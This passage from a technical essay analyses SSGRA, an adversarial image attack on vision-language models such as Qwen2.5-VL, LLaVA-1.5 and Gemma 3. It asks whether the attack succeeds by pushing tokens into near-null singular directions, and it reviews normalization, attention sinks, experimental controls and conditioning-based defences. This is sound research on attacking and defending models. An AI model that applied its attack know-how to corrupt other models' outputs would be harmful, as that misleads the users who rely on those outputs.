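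The condition number can also be misleadingly low. Savostianova and colleagues define it through the pseudo-inverse, which leaves out singular values of exactly zero. By this definition, diag(10, 1, 0) has a condition number of only 10, even though it maps the signal (0, 0, 1) to zero. If that signal is perturbed along the first axis, the output consists entirely of the perturbation.

In the example, the perturbation lowers the token's alignment with the bottom direction from 100% to 99% and raises its alignment with the top one. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found the opposite, a drift towards the bottom subspaces. If near-null directions explain why attacks on vision-language models succeed, it is probably because the attacks move the signal into those directions.

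### Normalization after a weak output

The perturbation in the example changes the output by 1 whether the signal is weak or strong. The near-null direction makes the attack worse only if later layers respond to the proportion between signal and perturbation, and normalization layers can cause them to do that. RMSNorm divides a token h with d entries by the typical size of those entries:

h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

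It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which the following examples leave out. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero.

If ε is zero, RMSNorm turns the clean output (0, 0, 0.001) into (0, 0, 1.73) and the perturbed output (1, 0, 0.001) into (1.73, 0, 0.002). The two normalized vectors have the same length but are almost perpendicular. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the clean output grows only to 0.87, and an output of 0.00001 would grow only to 0.01. ε therefore limits how much normalization can amplify a signal that the layer has shrunk to almost nothing.

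Normalization can also undo an attack. In the earlier example of erasure, an attack moved 99% of the token (2, 1, 2) into the third direction, and the layer's output shrank from (20, 1, 0.002) to about (2.7, 0.13, 0.003). RMSNorm turns these outputs into (1.73, 0.09, 0.0002) and (1.73, 0.08, 0.002), which are almost the same. An attack that weakens a signal evenly does no harm if a normalization layer immediately follows. To do harm, the attack must also change the proportions within the signal, or the weakened signal must compete with something else.

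### The route around the layer

In a transformer, the competing signal comes from the skip connection, so it matters where the model normalizes. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied LLaMA-2, a family of language models that applies RMSNorm before every attention part, every feed-forward part and the final matrix. The language models in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 also normalize before each part, and LLaVA-1.5's is derived from LLaMA-2. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues call one of their models LLaVA-1.5 but cite the paper on a different model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, so there is some doubt about which one they tested. Gemma 3 normalizes each part's input, and also its output before the skip connection adds it to the token.

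In the models that normalize only the input, each part computes

h + F(RMSNorm(h))

where h is the token and F is the attention or feed-forward computation. Nothing restores a weak output of F to full size before the addition. Even so, without the normalization, the skip connection reduces the highest possible R for the example layer from 10,000 to about 11. The later layers lose this layer's update to the token but still receive the token itself.

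Losing one layer's update may do little harm. Cancedda removed parts of the feed-forward output in LLaMA-2 13B, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The effects were far larger at two of the 40 layers than at any other. An attacker who weakens a single layer's output would therefore need to pick one of the few layers where the effect is large, as SSGRA's layer selection is meant to do, or weaken many layers at once.

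Gemma 3's second normalization enlarges weak outputs before they reach the skip connection, which should make them easier for a perturbation to overwhelm. Yet SSGRA gained least on Gemma 3, whereas relative sensitivity alone would predict that near-null directions do the most harm there. Erasure fits this weak result better, since the same normalization would restore an evenly weakened output to full size. Gemma 3 also has fewer layers with very small singular values, which could explain the result by itself.

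### The cost of moving a representation

To erase a signal, an attacker first has to turn the token towards the layer's bottom subspace. How far it has to turn depends on how much of the token already lies there. A token in LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 entries. If it points in a random direction, the ten right singular vectors with the smallest singular values hold on average 10/4,096 of its squared length, or 0.24%.

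If the alignment is sin²θ, the token makes an angle of 90° − θ with the bottom subspace. An alignment of 0.24% corresponds to θ = 2.8°, and one of 10% to θ = 18.4°. A token of length 1 that turns from one to the other and keeps its length has to change by at least

2 · sin((18.4° − 2.8°)/2) = 0.27

The part of the token outside the bottom subspace shrinks by 5%, from cos 2.8° to cos 18.4°. If that part shrinks by the same proportion in every direction and the layer completely erases the bottom directions, the layer's output also shrinks by 5%. The same calculation gives these results for other alignments.

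| Alignment after the move | Change in the token, relative to its length | Reduction in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 27% | 5% |
| 50% | 72% | 29% |
| 75% | 96% | 50% |
| 99% | 130% | 90% |

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues show their measured alignments only in charts. They also don't state how many bottom directions SSGRA targets. A larger subspace would start with a higher alignment, but it would also include directions with larger singular values, along which the layer erases less.

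Feed-forward networks can make the reductions somewhat larger, because they multiply the outputs of the gate and up matrices. If both outputs shrink by 5%, the product shrinks by roughly 10%, and if both shrink by half, it shrinks by roughly three quarters. For both to shrink, the token must lie in the bottom subspaces of both matrices, and those subspaces generally point in different directions.

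The token has to change by a much larger fraction than the image. If an image's pixel values have a typical size of 0.5, the largest budget in the SSGRA experiments, 0.005, changes the image by 1% of its length. To change a token by 27%, the earlier layers must multiply the relative change by 27. This is not implausible, since it requires growth of only 11% per block over the 32 blocks of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder. But Savostianova and colleagues prove that the relative sensitivity of several layers in a row is at most the product of their individual worst cases. At least some of the earlier layers must therefore respond strongly to small changes, so the attack depends on amplification in those layers even if it then exploits a near-null direction.

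An attacker who can change a token by 27% could affect the output more by moving the token along the layer's top singular direction. Suppose a layer leaves the length of ordinary tokens unchanged but has a top singular value of 10. A 27% change along the top direction moves the output by 2.7 times its original length, compared with the 5% reduction from moving the token towards the bottom direction. Such layers may not be rare, since 46 of the 245 non-attention layers that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues examined in Qwen2.5-VL have a top singular value above 10.

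The 5% figure assumes that the rest of the token shrinks evenly. An attacker could do more damage by removing only the part that later layers use. If that part holds 5% of the token's squared length, its length is √0.05 ≈ 22% of the token's. Moving it into a near-null direction means removing it and adding an equally long component in that direction, which changes the token by √2 · 22% ≈ 32%. Deleting it would have the same effect on the layer's output but change the token by only 22%. Reversing it, so that it supports the opposite conclusion, would change the token by 45%. The near-null direction is the better choice only if the earlier layers make it much easier to reach, for example by amplifying perturbations that end up there.

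In the table, reaching an alignment of 75% changes the token by 96% of its length, and the skip connection passes that change to the later layers. Those layers would receive a very different token even if the targeted layer had no near-null directions. SSGRA could therefore work because the change is so large, with the bottom subspaces serving only as a convenient target for the optimizer.

### Whether weak directions carry information

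The calculation starts from a random token, but training might place useful information in the weak directions. An attacker would then not have to move the signal as far, and a small perturbation might overwhelm the little signal that gets through. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) looked for such information in the language models BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

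They compared each weight matrix with a random one. For a large random matrix with entries of standard deviation s, and dimensions m and n with m the smaller, the singular values lie between

s√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n · (1 + √(m/n))

Values outside this range indicate that training has changed the matrix. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so some near-null directions arise by chance. A random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a largest singular value of 2 typically has a smallest singular value on the order of 0.0002. The gate matrix in Qwen2.5-VL's language model has more than five times as many outputs as inputs. In a random matrix of this shape, the smallest singular value would be about 39% of the largest, so any near-null directions in the gate matrix would have to come from training.

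Staats and colleagues then checked whether the right singular vectors line up with structure in the data. They computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs, which describes how the entries vary together, and compared its eigenvectors with the singular vectors. In one of BERT's up matrices, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum overlapped with an eigenvector by more than 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. That is a large overlap in 768 dimensions, and it was much lower in the middle of the spectrum. In Pythia's up and down matrices and Llama's gate and up matrices, singular vectors with the smallest singular values also overlapped with eigenvectors, but the matrices that process the output of attention showed almost no such overlap in most blocks.

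We can't tell from an overlap whether the layer keeps useful information in a weak direction or has learned to suppress something useless. The measure takes the best match among all eigenvectors, regardless of how much the data vary along them. Training could have shrunk a direction because the data vary strongly along it in a way that interferes with the task, or left it weak because the data hardly vary along it.

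Staats and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing singular values from Pythia. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the largest values did the most damage. But in the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. Their explanation is that in a matrix that isn't square, every singular value starts well above zero, so training can change a direction's weight relative to the others by lowering its singular value.

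This shows that small singular values matter, but not that near-null ones do. Zeroing a singular value that is already zero changes nothing, so the damage must come from directions along which the layer still passes on a useful amount of signal. BERT's up matrices have four times as many outputs as inputs, and in a random matrix of that shape, even the smallest singular value is a third as large as the largest.

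Fine-tuning seems to make the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but when they removed them afterwards, it fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning stores much of what it adds in these directions. But only the models fine-tuned after the removal could adapt to it, so the comparison probably overstates how much more important the small values become.

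Small singular values matter more in some networks than in others. In an ordinary image classifier with fully connected layers, Staats and colleagues removed the smallest 20% of the singular values from three layers with almost no loss of accuracy. The same change did considerable damage to a version whose training kept its weights close to their random starting values. Its layers seem to have relied on small details of the signal that the ordinary network didn't need.

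None of these experiments included an attack. They make it more plausible that the network needs signals that a layer passes on only weakly, which an attacker could overwhelm. They don't support the idea that useful information is lost in directions that the layer almost erases.

### Near-null for one matrix, useful to another

A near-null direction of one matrix can also matter because another part of the network uses it. The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding matrix, converts each token's final vector into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. A signal along its near-null directions barely affects the scores directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA-2 7B whose output lies mostly along these directions but still changes the model's predictions, because a normalization layer just before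 the matrix rescales the whole vector.

Suppose the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001) is the unembedding matrix for a vocabulary of three words, and a normalization layer before it scales every token to length 3. The token (2, 1, 2) gets the scores (20, 1, 0.002), which give the first word a probability of almost 100%. If a neuron adds 10 along the third direction, the token becomes (2, 1, 12), which normalization shrinks to (0.49, 0.25, 2.95). The scores become (4.9, 0.25, 0.003), and the first word's probability drops to about 98%, while the ranking of the words stays the same.

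An attacker could use the same mechanism even if there is no signal along the near-null direction to begin with, but the effect would be limited. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports a large effect on the model's uncertainty but little effect on the ranking of words. If a vision-language model always chooses the most likely word, lower confidence alone would not change its answer. Earlier in the network, the same shrinking would weaken a layer's update to the token, but the skip connection would partly make up for this.

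Cancedda studied the weakest 5% of the unembedding matrix's input directions in LLaMA-2 (256 of 5,120 in the 13B model). Some layers produce outputs that lie mostly along these "dark" directions. To test whether removing them affects the model's predictions, Cancedda ran 405 English prompts through the model with a filter that kept only certain groups of directions. When the filter was applied to the output of the feed-forward network in layer 3, predictions stayed poor until it let the weakest 5% through.

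The model turned out to use the dark directions for attention. An attention head has to distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In LLaMA-2 13B, layer 3 adds a very large vector to this token, almost entirely along the dark directions. The vector attracts attention to the token in later layers. The model removes the vector shortly before the output, so it has little effect on the choice of the next word.

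Two further tests confirmed this role. When Cancedda swapped the filtered components between prompts, the last 5% no longer made a special difference. Swapping leaves the first token intact because that token is the same in every prompt. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, restoring the last 5% again suddenly improved the predictions.

Removing other directions did less harm. With the dark directions kept, removing 25% of all directions after layer 12 raised the average prediction loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. After a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears, the model produced fragments of letters and numbers when a filter at layer 3 weakened the dark signals, but it wrote coherent sentences about bears when a filter removed about as many directions and kept the dark ones.

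The same direction can therefore be close to null for the unembedding matrix and essential to the attention layers before it, so one matrix's small singular values are weak evidence of what the whole network ignores. An attack could also push tokens in a direction that is near-null for one layer and do damage because another layer responds to it strongly. The first layer would suppress the change in its own output, but the skip connection would carry it to the second.

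Attention sinks are one place where this might happen. The fragments that LLaMA-2 produced without its dark signals resemble the meaningless answers that SSGRA caused in Qwen2.5-VL, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because the subspaces that SSGRA targets need not overlap with the dark directions of the unembedding matrix. An attacker also cannot change the first token through the image, because the image tokens come after it and each text token receives information only from earlier tokens. The attack would have to turn image tokens into additional sinks that draw attention away from useful tokens. Cancedda found that some tokens in ordinary text receive unusually high attention and have unusually large dark components, but could not establish whether they act as sinks.

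## Do the attack experiments single out near-null directions?

SSGRA damaged Qwen2.5-VL's answers far more than six competing attacks did, so pushing tokens towards bottom subspaces is an effective attack on at least one model. The near-null hypothesis also requires that the damage come from the layers erasing what lies in those subspaces. The damage could instead come from the choice of layers, from how far the tokens move, or from an objective that is easy to optimize.

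### The evidence from Qwen2.5-VL

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tuned SSGRA on Qwen2.5-VL and arrived at λ = 0, which leaves only the alignment term. The objective then had no term for the model's answer or for how much the altered image's representations differed from the original ones. SSGRA still did more damage than attacks designed to change either one directly.

The table gives the average BERTScore F1 for SSGRA and for the strongest competing attack at each budget. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

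| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL: best rival | Qwen2.5-VL: SSGRA | LLaVA-1.5: best rival | LLaVA-1.5: SSGRA | Gemma 3: best rival | Gemma 3: SSGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.886 | 0.816 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.886 | 0.903 |
| 0.0025 | 0.877 | 0.768 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 0.003 | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.873 |
| 0.0035 | 0.864 | 0.704 | 0.895 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.868 |
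| 0.004 | 0.861 | 0.754 | 0.892 | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| 0.0045 | 0.856 | 0.687 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| 0.005 | 0.845 | 0.724 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

The gap on Qwen2.5-VL is too large to be due to chance. At a budget of 0.0045, SSGRA's scores have a standard deviation of 0.206 across 100 images, so their average has a standard error of about 0.02. The gap is 0.169, about eight times the standard error.

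Two ablations on Qwen2.5-VL test the attack's design. In the first, removing the alignment term weakened the attack at every budget, especially at larger ones. But the tuned attack uses only the alignment term, and the version without it uses only the term borrowed from the Blockwise Similarity Attack (BSA), so this ablation largely repeats the comparison with BSA.

The second ablation is more informative. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues kept the form of the objective but rewarded alignment with the top subspaces instead of the bottom ones. The resulting attack did only minor damage, so SSGRA's success depends on which subspace it targets. This is their best evidence for the hypothesis, but the ablation compares only the two ends of the spectrum.

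### Weaker results on the other models

On Gemma 3, SSGRA shows no advantage. At the largest budget, BSA scores 0.847 and SSGRA 0.849, so BSA is marginally stronger. That difference, like most of the others, is smaller than its standard error. The clearest difference is at the smallest budget, where the cross-entropy attack beats SSGRA by 0.017. By ROUGE-L, a competing attack is stronger than SSGRA at five of the seven budgets. The margin is widest at a budget of 0.002, where the cross-entropy attack scores 0.289 and SSGRA 0.407.

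LLaVA-1.5 falls in between. SSGRA is slightly weaker than the best rival by both measures at a budget of 0.0025, but stronger at every larger budget. The standard deviation of its scores rises from 0.027 at 0.0025 to 0.213 at 0.0045, which suggests that a few answers scored very low. For example, if 94 answers scored 0.87 and six scored 0, as an empty answer would, the average would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.21, close to the reported values. The best rival's scores at that budget would fit two zeros. On these assumptions, about half of the 7.46% gain would come from four additional images that scored 0.

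The preprint lists the spread of SSGRA's ROUGE-L scores on Qwen2.5-VL at the largest budget as 0.200 in one table and 0.020 in another. Neither this discrepancy nor the miscalculated gain of 97.93% affects the conclusion that SSGRA did much better on this model.

At the largest budget, SSGRA's ROUGE-L scores on Qwen2.5-VL average 0.205 for precision but only 0.005 for recall. If the clean answers were about 60 words long, each answer to an altered image would share an average of 0.3 words with the clean one. Precision could average 20% with so little overlap only if many of the answers contained just one or two recognizable words.

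The collapse of Qwen2.5-VL's answers suggests that the altered image tokens disrupted text generation, for example by drawing attention away from the text. Erasing the image's meaning alone would not obviously cause this collapse, because a language model that gets no useful information from an image still has an intact prompt and could write a fluent sentence about the wrong scene, as LLaVA-1.5 did with the ambulance.

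### What the singular-value counts measure

To explain the differences between the models, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues counted the layers with very large or very small singular values. They left out the attention matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The last five rows classify each layer by its smallest singular value.

| Singular value | Qwen2.5-VL (245 layers) | LLaVA-1.5 (206 layers) | Gemma 3 (221 layers) |
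|---|---|---|---|
| Largest above 10 | 46 (18.78%) | 40 (19.42%) | 25 (11.31%) |
| Largest above 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.90%) |
| Smallest below 0.01 | 62 (25.31%) | 60 (29.13%) | 32 (14.48%) |
| Smallest below 0.001 | 61 (24.90%) | 57 (27.67%) | 27 (12.22%) |
| Smallest below 0.0001 | 24 (9.80%) | 26 (12.62%) | 6 (2.71%) |
| Smallest below 0.00001 | 3 (1.22%) | 4 (1.94%) | 3 (1.36%) |
| Smallest below 0.000001 | 0 | 1 (0.49%) | 0 |

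LLaVA-1.5 has a higher proportion of near-null directions than Qwen2.5-VL at every cut-off, but SSGRA's gain on it is smaller. This contradicts the paper's claim that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest proportion, which it presents as consistent with SSGRA's large gains on that model. Gemma 3 has the smallest gain and, at most cut-offs, the lowest proportion. But it also has the smallest proportion of layers with a singular value above 10, so the same comparison would equally support the view that large singular values make a model vulnerable. With only three models, which also differ in size, image encoder and normalization, the counts cannot separate these explanations.

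The counts are also of layers, while the hypothesis is about directions. A layer with one singular value below 0.001 counts as much as a layer with a thousand. The counts also seem to omit exact null directions. Each of the 28 down matrices in Qwen2.5-VL's language model has at least 15,360 of them, but the row for values below 0.000001 includes no layers from this model. The analysis probably used a compact form of the SVD, which lists only as many singular values as the matrix's smaller dimension. If the attack used the same form, its bottom subspace for a down matrix contained directions that the layer still passes on and left out those it maps to zero.

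A layer's shape seems to explain most of the remaining pattern. Each attention part has query, key and value matrices, plus an output matrix that processes the averaged values. In Qwen2.5-VL, all 60 output matrices are square, as is the first matrix of the small network that merges image tokens, for a total of 61. In the published design of LLaVA-1.5, 56 output matrices and one matrix in the connector between the image encoder and the language model are square, for a total of 57. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only the 27 output matrices of the image encoder are square. Each total equals the number of layers in that model with a singular value below 0.001.

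The match is unlikely to be a coincidence in all three models, though it does not prove that the same layers are involved. Square matrices tend to have a few near-null directions by chance. In the earlier example of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two or three singular values would be below 0.001. Gemma 3 may have fewer layers with near-null directions simply because its language model's output matrices are not square.

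Under BSA, the drift towards the bottom subspaces appeared in the gate and up matrices, which are not square, but not in the attention layers. If the layers with a singular value below 0.001 are the square ones, at most one other matrix in Qwen2.5-VL has a singular value below 0.01. The drift would then have occurred mostly in layers without near-null directions by the preprint's cut-offs. The weakest directions in those layers could still be weak compared with the layers' other directions, but the counts don't include that ratio.

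Fixed cut-offs are also a problem because the scale of a weight matrix is partly arbitrary. The gate and up matrices receive tokens from a normalization layer that multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Dividing all these factors by 10 and multiplying both matrices by 10 would leave the model's answers unchanged but raise a singular value of 0.0005 to 0.005, above the 0.001 cut-off. Uneven factors can even remove a near-null direction from the weights. An identity matrix after factors of 10, 1 and 0.001 gives the same output as the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001) after factors of 1. A comparison between models should therefore account for the factors and divide each singular value by a typical value for its layer.

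### Why the top subspace is a weak control

Comparing attacks on the bottom and top subspaces may not isolate the effect of their singular values. Trained weights adapt to the data, so ordinary tokens may already lie largely in the top subspace. Suppose a token has half of its squared length there. Raising that share to 99% turns the token by 39 degrees and changes it by 67% of its length. Raising the share in a bottom subspace from 0.3% to 99% would change the token by 130% of its length. The top-subspace attack might then do little damage because it requires a much smaller change.

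Pushing tokens towards a layer's top singular vectors could also preserve the information that matters most for the answer. *Spectral Stratification of Semantic Abstraction in Vision-Language Models* found that, in several models trained to match images with text, the leading principal components of the embeddings (the directions along which they vary most) carried broad concepts, while later ones carried finer distinctions. Keeping only the leading components preserved coarse retrieval but made fine-grained retrieval worse. If the layer's top singular vectors overlap with such components, the push could preserve the concept "dog" but lose the breed. The overlap is uncertain because principal components describe the data, while singular vectors describe the weights.

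The control also does not test the usual explanation based on large singular values. That explanation predicts that the perturbation lies along the top directions, but the control rewards alignment of the whole token with them. If a clean token (3, 0, 0) enters the example layer, its alignment with the top direction is already 100%, so changing it cannot raise the control's score. Reversing it to (−3, 0, 0) would change the output by 60, the most possible without making the token longer, but would leave the alignment at 100%. A better control would reward the size of the change in the layer's output, ‖W(z(xₐ) − z(x))‖, where z(x) and z(xₐ) are the clean and altered tokens.

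### Controls that could isolate the singular values

The simplest missing control is an attack that targets a random subspace. Ten random directions hold about as much of a random token's squared length as the ten with the smallest singular values. An attack that rewards alignment with the random directions therefore has to move tokens about as far, but has no special tendency to move them into directions the layer erases. If it damaged the answers as much as SSGRA does, any target far from the clean token would work about as well. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' ablations include neither this control nor one that targets a subspace from the middle of the spectrum.

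Other attacks also steer representations towards a target without aiming at near-null directions. *Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* uses only a model's image encoder and moves the image's features towards a text the attacker chose. SSGRA also has a consistent target, though it is a subspace instead of a text. BSA, by contrast, pushes a token away from its original direction without specifying a new one. A consistent target might matter when a model has many image tokens. If SSGRA pushes all of them into the same few directions, they become more alike, and the model could fail to distinguish one part of the image from another even if no layer erases anything.

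Testing a mid-spectrum subspace would help check for this, but the result would need careful interpretation, because ordinary tokens may have more of their length there than at the bottom of the spectrum, and the directions may carry different information. It would be better to test many groups of directions across the spectrum. If the singular values matter, the damage should increase as they approach zero, even among groups that hold similar shares of the clean tokens' length.

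These attacks should also be compared at equal displacement, because the same pixel budget may move the tokens entering the targeted layer further in one subspace than in another. The earlier layers amplify some changes more than others. Researchers could stop each attack when it has changed those tokens by, say, 50% of their length, and then compare the model's answers. If attacks on the bottom subspace still caused the most damage, the size of the displacement alone could not explain the difference.

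Researchers could test for erasure more directly by editing the weights. They could take an image altered by SSGRA, raise the targeted layers' smallest singular values to a typical value, and run the image again without further optimization. If those layers had erased the useful signal, the answer should improve. If the answer stayed meaningless, the damage must have come by another route, such as the skip connections. The edited model would also have to answer correctly on clean images, since amplifying a weak direction could itself cause errors.

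### Layer choice and optimization

SSGRA has another advantage over BSA, unrelated to singular values. It targets only the layers that did best in validation, whereas BSA uses every block. Focusing on a few sensitive layers might strengthen BSA too.

Depth could make a large difference. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found that adversarial fine-tuning puts most of a model's robustness in its shallow layers, near the input. They studied defended models, whereas SSGRA attacked undefended ones, but their result shows that layers at different depths can play very different roles. SSGRA's targets in Qwen2.5-VL may lie early in the model. The attack needed 13.1 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 29.4 trillion for BSA, possibly because it can stop computing after the last targeted layer. The preprint describes SSGRA as needing less computation on this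 model than every competitor, although two of them needed only 6.14 trillion operations.

A fair comparison would choose layers separately for each objective. Layers that suit an attack on the bottom subspace may not suit an attack on the top subspace, so reusing them would put the top-subspace control at a disadvantage. Layers for BSA and the random-subspace attack should also be chosen separately, with the same number of validation images and trials for each attack.

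Every attack also ran for 1,000 steps, which may not have been enough. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the strongest possible attack cannot become weaker as the budget grows. But SSGRA's BERTScore on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.704 to 0.754 between budgets of 0.0035 and 0.004, and from 0.687 to 0.724 between 0.0045 and 0.005. Either the optimization stopped before reaching the best perturbation, or greater alignment did not always produce a worse answer. Scores for some competing attacks also rose at larger budgets.

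If the competing attacks needed more steps, SSGRA might lead partly because its search is easier, as one would expect from the gradient-masking account. Longer runs would help to settle this, especially if they tracked the score and the alignment over time. If the alignment kept rising after the score stopped falling, or the score fell well before the alignment rose, alignment would be a poor explanation of the damage.

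No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments or published a reply to them between July and early October 2026. Replication would be especially useful because comparisons between attacks can change considerably with the set-up, as GRILL's results on autoencoders did between versions.

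## Does evening out the singular values make networks more robust?

If near-null directions make networks vulnerable, raising the smallest singular values should make networks more robust. Researchers could also lower the largest values or set the smallest to zero, and the competing explanations predict different results for each change.

| Explanation | Lower the largest values | Raise the smallest values | Set the smallest values to zero |
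|---|---|---|---|
| Large values carry the attack | More robust | No gain | No change |
| Near-null directions are an attack surface | Some gain, because earlier layers amplify the attack less | More robust | Still vulnerable |
| Small values hide vulnerability | No clear prediction | Weak attacks work better, but real robustness stays the same | Still fragile, and still hidden |
| Small values remove useful features | More robust if the network then relies on more features | More robust if those directions hold useful features | Features stay lost |

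Setting the smallest singular values to zero should make almost no difference under any explanation. It turns the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001) into diag(10, 1, 0), which changes the output for a token of length 3 by at most 0.003. But it lowers the condition number, as Savostianova and colleagues define it, from 10,000 to 10, so a lower condition number doesn't always mean the weakness is gone.

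### An early test on handwritten digits

Singh and colleagues added an orthogonality penalty to the training loss. For a layer with weight matrix W, the penalty grows with the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This difference is zero when all of W's singular values equal 1. They chose the penalty's strength using each layer's condition number and the network's accuracy on ordinary images, not the results of attacks.

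The table shows their results for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The condition number is for the worst layer, and the last three columns give percent accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at three perturbation sizes.

| Training | Largest condition number | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 | Size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.56 | 79.1 | 19.0 | 2.4 |
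| With the penalty | 3.73 | 87.6 | 38.5 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial | 121.78 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 23.49 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.9 |

The penalty helped against small perturbations but made almost no difference at size 0.3. Stronger attacks gave a similar result. The penalty raised accuracy from 20.5% to 46.4% against a six-step attack of size 0.1, but only from 0.7% to 3.2% against a nine-step attack of size 0.15. It also raised accuracy from 82.6% to 87.5% against perturbations of size 0.3 computed on a different network. Those perturbations don't depend on the defended network's gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain this gain.

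However, the condition number did not predict which networks were robust. Adversarial training made the worst layer's condition number about seven times as large, yet it raised accuracy against perturbations of size 0.3 from 2.4% to 87.3%. Singh and colleagues tested two network designs on pictures of digits and of clothing, and in all four combinations adversarial training worsened the conditioning but protected the network much better than the penalty did. Poor conditioning therefore cannot be the main cause of vulnerability to this attack.

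These accuracies may overstate how robust the adversarially trained networks are, because Singh and colleagues tested them only with the one-step attack. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 96.6% to 97.9% as the perturbations grew from 0.1 to 0.3, so the attack must have missed perturbations that do more damage.

*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) also reports that adversarial training pushes weight matrices towards low rank, where a few singular values dominate. Encouraging low rank directly, mainly by penalizing the sum of the singular values, improved robustness, though less than adversarial training did. Barsbey and colleagues found that a similar penalty made networks less robust, but they held the weights' overall size fixed, so the largest singular values had to grow. Without that restriction, the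 penalty shrinks large and small singular values alike, which may explain the different results.

### Keeping singular values in a narrow band

Savostianova and colleagues wanted to compress networks without making them more fragile. Their method, CondLR, writes each weight matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small square matrix. The matrix S then contains all the nonzero singular values. After each training step, the method calculates their root mean square s and moves any value outside the band

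[s − h, s + h], with h = τs/(2 + τ)

to the nearest edge. The condition number of S is then at most 1 + τ.

If S is diag(10, 1, 0.001) and τ is 0.1, then s is 5.80 and the band runs from 5.53 to 6.08. The method changes S to diag(6.08, 5.53, 5.53), which removes the near-null direction but also cuts the largest singular value by 39%.

They tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using FGSM as the only attack. The table gives accuracy in percent at the largest perturbation for each dataset. The low-rank networks have half as many parameters as the ordinary one.

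| Training | Limit on the condition number | Digits, size 0.06 | CIFAR-10, size 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 93.3 | 46.4 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley SGD) | 1 | 95.0 | 45.1 |
| Orthogonal (Projected SGD) | 1 | 62.6 | 41.2 |
| Low-rank, no band (DLRT) | none | 92.5 | 32.3 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 1 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 96.7 | 52.1 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 96.1 | 48.8 |

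The band made low-rank networks more robust, but on CIFAR-10 all three perfectly conditioned networks (those with a condition number of 1) did worse than the ordinary network. Part of this gap reflects lower accuracy in general, since Projected SGD reached 85.8% on unaltered photographs, compared with 90.9% for ordinary training. With 80% compression, the best CondLR network reached 42.4% on CIFAR-10, also below the ordinary network.

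The low-rank networks also have many exact null directions. At 50% compression, a square layer keeps about 22% of its singular directions and maps the rest to zero. Yet the network with τ = 0.1 was more robust than the ordinary one on both datasets. So null directions alone don't make a network vulnerable to FGSM, although an attack that targets them might do more damage. Savostianova and colleagues blame the fragility of ordinary low-rank networks on singular values that grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.

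Convolutional layers complicate these comparisons. Such a layer slides small filters across the image. Savostianova and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both rearrange the filters into a matrix and control its singular values, which can differ greatly from the layer's own. The layer can therefore have null directions even when the matrix has a condition number of 1. For example, a single 3-by-3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 gives a matrix whose only singular value is 1, but the layer triples the pixel values of a uniform image and erases stripes that repeat every three pixels and average to zero.

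### Penalizing uneven singular values

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the strict band with a penalty:

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖

Here α² is the average of the squared singular values, I is the identity matrix, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero when all the singular values of S are equal and grows as their squares spread out. The method, RobustDLRT, also sets each layer's rank during training by dropping the smallest singular values.

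They prove that the condition number of S is at most exp(R/(√2σᵣ²)), where σᵣ is the smallest singular value they keep. If R is 0.1, this bound is about 1.07 for σᵣ = 1 but nearly 1,200 for σᵣ = 0.1. It is therefore of little use for near-null directions, and the method relies on setting the smallest singular values to zero. That should not remove the vulnerability if near-null directions cause it.

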